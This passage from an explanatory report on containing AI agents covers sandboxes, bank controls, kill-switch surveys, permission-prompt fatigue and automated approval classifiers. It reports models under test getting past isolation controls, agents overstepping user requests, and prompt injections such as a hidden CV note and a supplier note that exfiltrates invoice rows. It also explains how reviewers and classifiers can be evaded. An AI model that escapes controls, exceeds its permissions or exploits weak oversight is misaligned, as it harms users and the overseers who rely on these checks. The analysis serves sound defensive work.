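Isolation can also block a company's own security software. Many companies install software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious programs. This software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single program. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

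Strict isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork in the virtual machine, and whenever the machine failed to start, the assistant couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left the code inside. It also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer, partly because some have to work with other programs there. Administrators now have to decide which of those connectors to trust.

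A sandbox that stops malicious code from spreading can still let malicious text through. After the phishing test, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt that had worked in their internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Starting each session in a fresh sandbox also doesn't remove malicious text from notes the agent keeps outside the sandbox.

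The following table assumes that each measure works as its designers intended, which Copilot's code sandbox did not.

| Measure | Data leaving | Records changed | Wrong answers | Spread to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that limits files | Limits what code can read and steal | Protects files outside the sandbox, but not records the agent edits through its tools | No protection | Contains code, but not text the agent posts elsewhere |
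| No network access for code | Stops code from sending data, but not email or other tools | Stops code from reaching remote databases | No protection | Stops code from contacting other machines |
| List of approved addresses | Blocks unknown addresses, but not approved services that pass data on | Little protection, because the company's own systems are usually on the list | No protection | Blocks unlisted systems only |
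| Saved copies of web pages | Closes the browsing exit | Stops changes made by browsing live sites | No protection, and old pages can add errors | Stops contact with live sites, but saved pages can still carry instructions |
| No sending or writing through apps | Closes email and posts as exits | Protects the records in those apps | No protection | Stops the agent from planting text in those apps |
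| Logins kept outside the sandbox | Protects the logins, but not other data | Limits changes to those the restricted pass allows | No protection | Makes it harder to log in to other systems |
| Fresh sandbox for each session | Removes files left from earlier sessions | No protection | Removes planted files, but not planted memories | Removes malicious code left in the sandbox |

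## What organisations restrict, and how well people check agents

Some companies already combine several of these limits. Several large and mid-sized American banks block outside agents from working inside customers' accounts and have tightened the rules for the agents they run themselves, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a November Reuters report based on unnamed banking and industry sources.

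### Two kinds of restriction at US banks

The outside agents are often AI assistants that customers have given their bank passwords. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup doesn't let such agents log in or make transactions, but allows read-only access through approved providers. The broker Charles Schwab is developing a connection that would let outside agents look up balances but not move money. In both cases, the agent gets less access than it would with the customer's password.

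Four of Reuters' sources said banks were separating internal agents from critical systems and reviewing "kill switches", which disconnect a malfunctioning agent from everything else. Two described tighter limits on agents' credentials and the systems they may use. Banks also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. Single sources mentioned limits on how long an agent may run and how much work it may do, and tests of backup processes for loan processing and fraud detection. Backups matter because a bank that can't process loans without its agent will hesitate to switch it off.

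The banks were reacting to an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached outside systems. Although the banks were worried about agents going rogue rather than malicious invoices, most of the limits work the same way whatever has misled the agent. However, a cap on workload, like RATION's running totals, would do little about the false account number in the seal invoice, and nobody would have a reason to use the kill switch.

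Separate records would help people check an agent's actions afterwards. One source said banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it, but did not include the text the agent had read.

Reuters describes what banks say they are doing but does not link any named bank to the internal controls. Some of these limits predate the July incident. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported that BNY's agents did not have broad access to company information, and that one of them wrote fixes for security flaws but submitted them to a human manager for approval.

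### Official advice and reported practice

The joint guidance that ASD's ACSC and its partners published in May 2026 recommends many of the same measures. It advises companies to widen an agent's access in stages, prevent agents from writing to logs, and have a person review any request to delete logs. It also recommends limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that accepts a false invoice might also treat the payment as too routine to need approval.

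The banks seem to depart from the agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Reuters reports that all major US banks use agents in areas including payments and wealth management. An agent can do harmless work in a payments department, but loan processing and financial-crime reviews are hard to describe as non-sensitive.

Surveys suggest that many other organisations could not stop an agent quickly. The largest, by the professional association ISACA (2026), polled people in fields such as IT audit and security. *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites surveys by two software companies, Kiteworks and Writer. The Russian security company Informzashchita supplied the figures in CNews' *86% организаций не готовы автоматически остановить скомпрометированного ИИ-агента*.

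| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident |
| Kiteworks | 225 security leaders | 60% lack the controls to stop a misbehaving agent rapidly |
| Writer | Method unverified, according to Wondrasek | 35% can't shut down a rogue agent |
| Informzashchita | No sample size given | 14% can detect a manipulated agent and block it automatically |

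These percentages measure different things. A company may be able to shut down an agent but not rapidly, and an auditor who doesn't know how long it would take may have a colleague who does. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. But ISACA reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. So at least 20% of respondents believed they could halt a system within an hour even though, as far as they knew, their organisation didn't regularly test whether it could.

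The vendors' figures deserve strong scepticism because these companies also have products to sell. Their results also conflict. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap*, whose figures match Kiteworks' survey, reports that 56 to 59% of organisations have adopted measures such as monitoring and human review. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey of 919 people by Gravitee, another vendor, in which only 21% could see what their agents were doing while the agents were running. The difference probably comes more from the surveys' wording than from the companies.

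Some respondents may also have no agent to stop, and so little reason to build a kill switch yet. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* reports that 38% of respondents to a Ponemon survey from March 2026 said their organisations had fully or partly adopted agentic AI.

None of these figures shows how many companies confine AI to internal use. Informzashchita comes closest to measuring the risk those companies face. It says that agents had access to outside emails, websites, documents or user requests in 34% of projects, up from 18% a year earlier. These may well be its own clients' projects, so the rise can't be generalised to all companies, but one would expect an increase as companies give agents more useful work.

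### What bans do to employees' own use

Since 2023, some banks, technology companies and government agencies have also banned their staff from using public AI tools. In *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI* (IBM, about 2024), Gomstyn and Jonker say that bans are easier to follow than complicated rules but frustrate employees who aren't given an approved tool. Some employees ignore the bans and swap tips online for hiding their use of ChatGPT. The industry calls this unapproved use "shadow AI".

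It is unclear how much unapproved AI use a ban causes. Gomstyn and Jonker cite a data protection firm that counted 6,352 attempts to enter corporate data into ChatGPT per 100,000 workers at its customers. A few employees could account for most of those attempts, and the figure doesn't compare companies with and without bans. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and introduced its own AI tool the following summer, which more than 200,000 employees took up within eight months, according to PYMNTS. So employees will use an approved tool if they have one, but the figure doesn't show whether they stopped using unapproved ones.

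The pump manufacturer's ban on customer-facing AI gives its accounts staff little reason to break the rules, because they have their own AI assistant. If the company banned that too, a clerk might paste the seal invoice into a personal chatbot. The chatbot couldn't draft a payment in the company's system, but it could still repeat the fraudster's account number, and the company would have no record of the conversation.

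### How often people catch a bad request

Many safety plans rely on a person as the final check. Under Meta's Rule of Two, human approval can substitute for a missing restriction, and Bank of America's chief executive argues that a human should stay involved when money leaves an account. According to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, 36% of organisations in ISACA's poll require human approval for most AI-generated actions.

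The best usage data come from Claude Code, which used to ask developers by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

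Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people were reading the permission prompts. The testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

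These people weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would, and Anthropic ran the study to support a product change. Even so, neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, which matches what other researchers report about fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through automatically, for instance because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do.

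People also approve unrequested actions that they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

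Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it two times out of three. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than the people who had no rules. Some of the approvals were harmless, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did. But a company that lets employees write their own rules may get many approval requests and few firm limits.

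Detecting a misled agent from its answers seems even harder. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts were often more easily fooled, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they saw the warnings as a sign of openness.

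### When approval works

An approval prompt can leave out what makes an action wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains instructions that make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful employee could easily approve it.

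Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
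| The above, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence and its source | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and linked that statement to the steps that proved it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance in a study of this size. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

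Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to office work. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the contrast suggests that the share of prompts that deserve a refusal matters as well as the number of prompts, probably because people stop checking when they rarely need to refuse one.

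Asking about more actions can therefore make a company less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a tiring reviewer. The share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops is

share stopped = share sent to the reviewer × share the reviewer catches

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, and an employee who reviews all of them catches 14% of the harmful ones, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment. If software instead sends the employee only the ten riskiest actions, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and the employee catches 70% of those, the employee stops 56% of all the harmful actions. Apart from the 14%, these numbers are invented, and the second arrangement depends on software that can pick the right ten. The paper's results also come from modelling, not from tests on people.

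An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks meant to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster could send the pump manufacturer a series of invoices with trivial discrepancies before sending a fraudulent one.

People may pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans. But the employee would approve the plan before the assistant opened the seal invoice, so this helps only if software then stops the assistant from departing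 from the plan.

A company can also check its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, rotating staff between tasks, and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from an approval. At the manufacturer, the purchasing manager who needs the seals by Friday shouldn't release the payment. Occasionally planting an invoice with the wrong account number would show whether whoever releases payments compares the numbers, and would give that person an error to find.

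### Letting software approve the routine cases

Anthropic concluded that if people approve nearly everything, software might as well handle the routine requests. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, starting with individual subscribers and small teams. In the experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. A tired reviewer would therefore have added almost nothing to the classifier, raising the total only to 943.

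Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The clearest sign that automated review helps against prompt injection comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In work commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's latest models had resisted nearly all of them without auto mode, so the test could show little about what it added.

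Automated checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, few enough for developers to keep working. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

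Passing the difficult cases back to people doesn't solve the problem either. In a third group in Yan's study, a model screened the agent's actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. Blocking actions that a company never wants is safer than asking someone to approve them.

Auto mode would also have trouble with the seal invoice. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools return, so an attacker's text can't manipulate it. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, the classifier also can't determine where the agent got a particular value. A similar check on the accounts assistant would receive the request to process invoices and a payment draft containing an account number, but not the invoice or the supplier record, so it couldn't detect that the number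 was false.

Ordinary software can compare the two numbers without any judgement. If the manufacturer receives 200 invoices a week and two of them list new bank details, an employee has to examine only those two, and has time to phone each supplier on a number the company already had.
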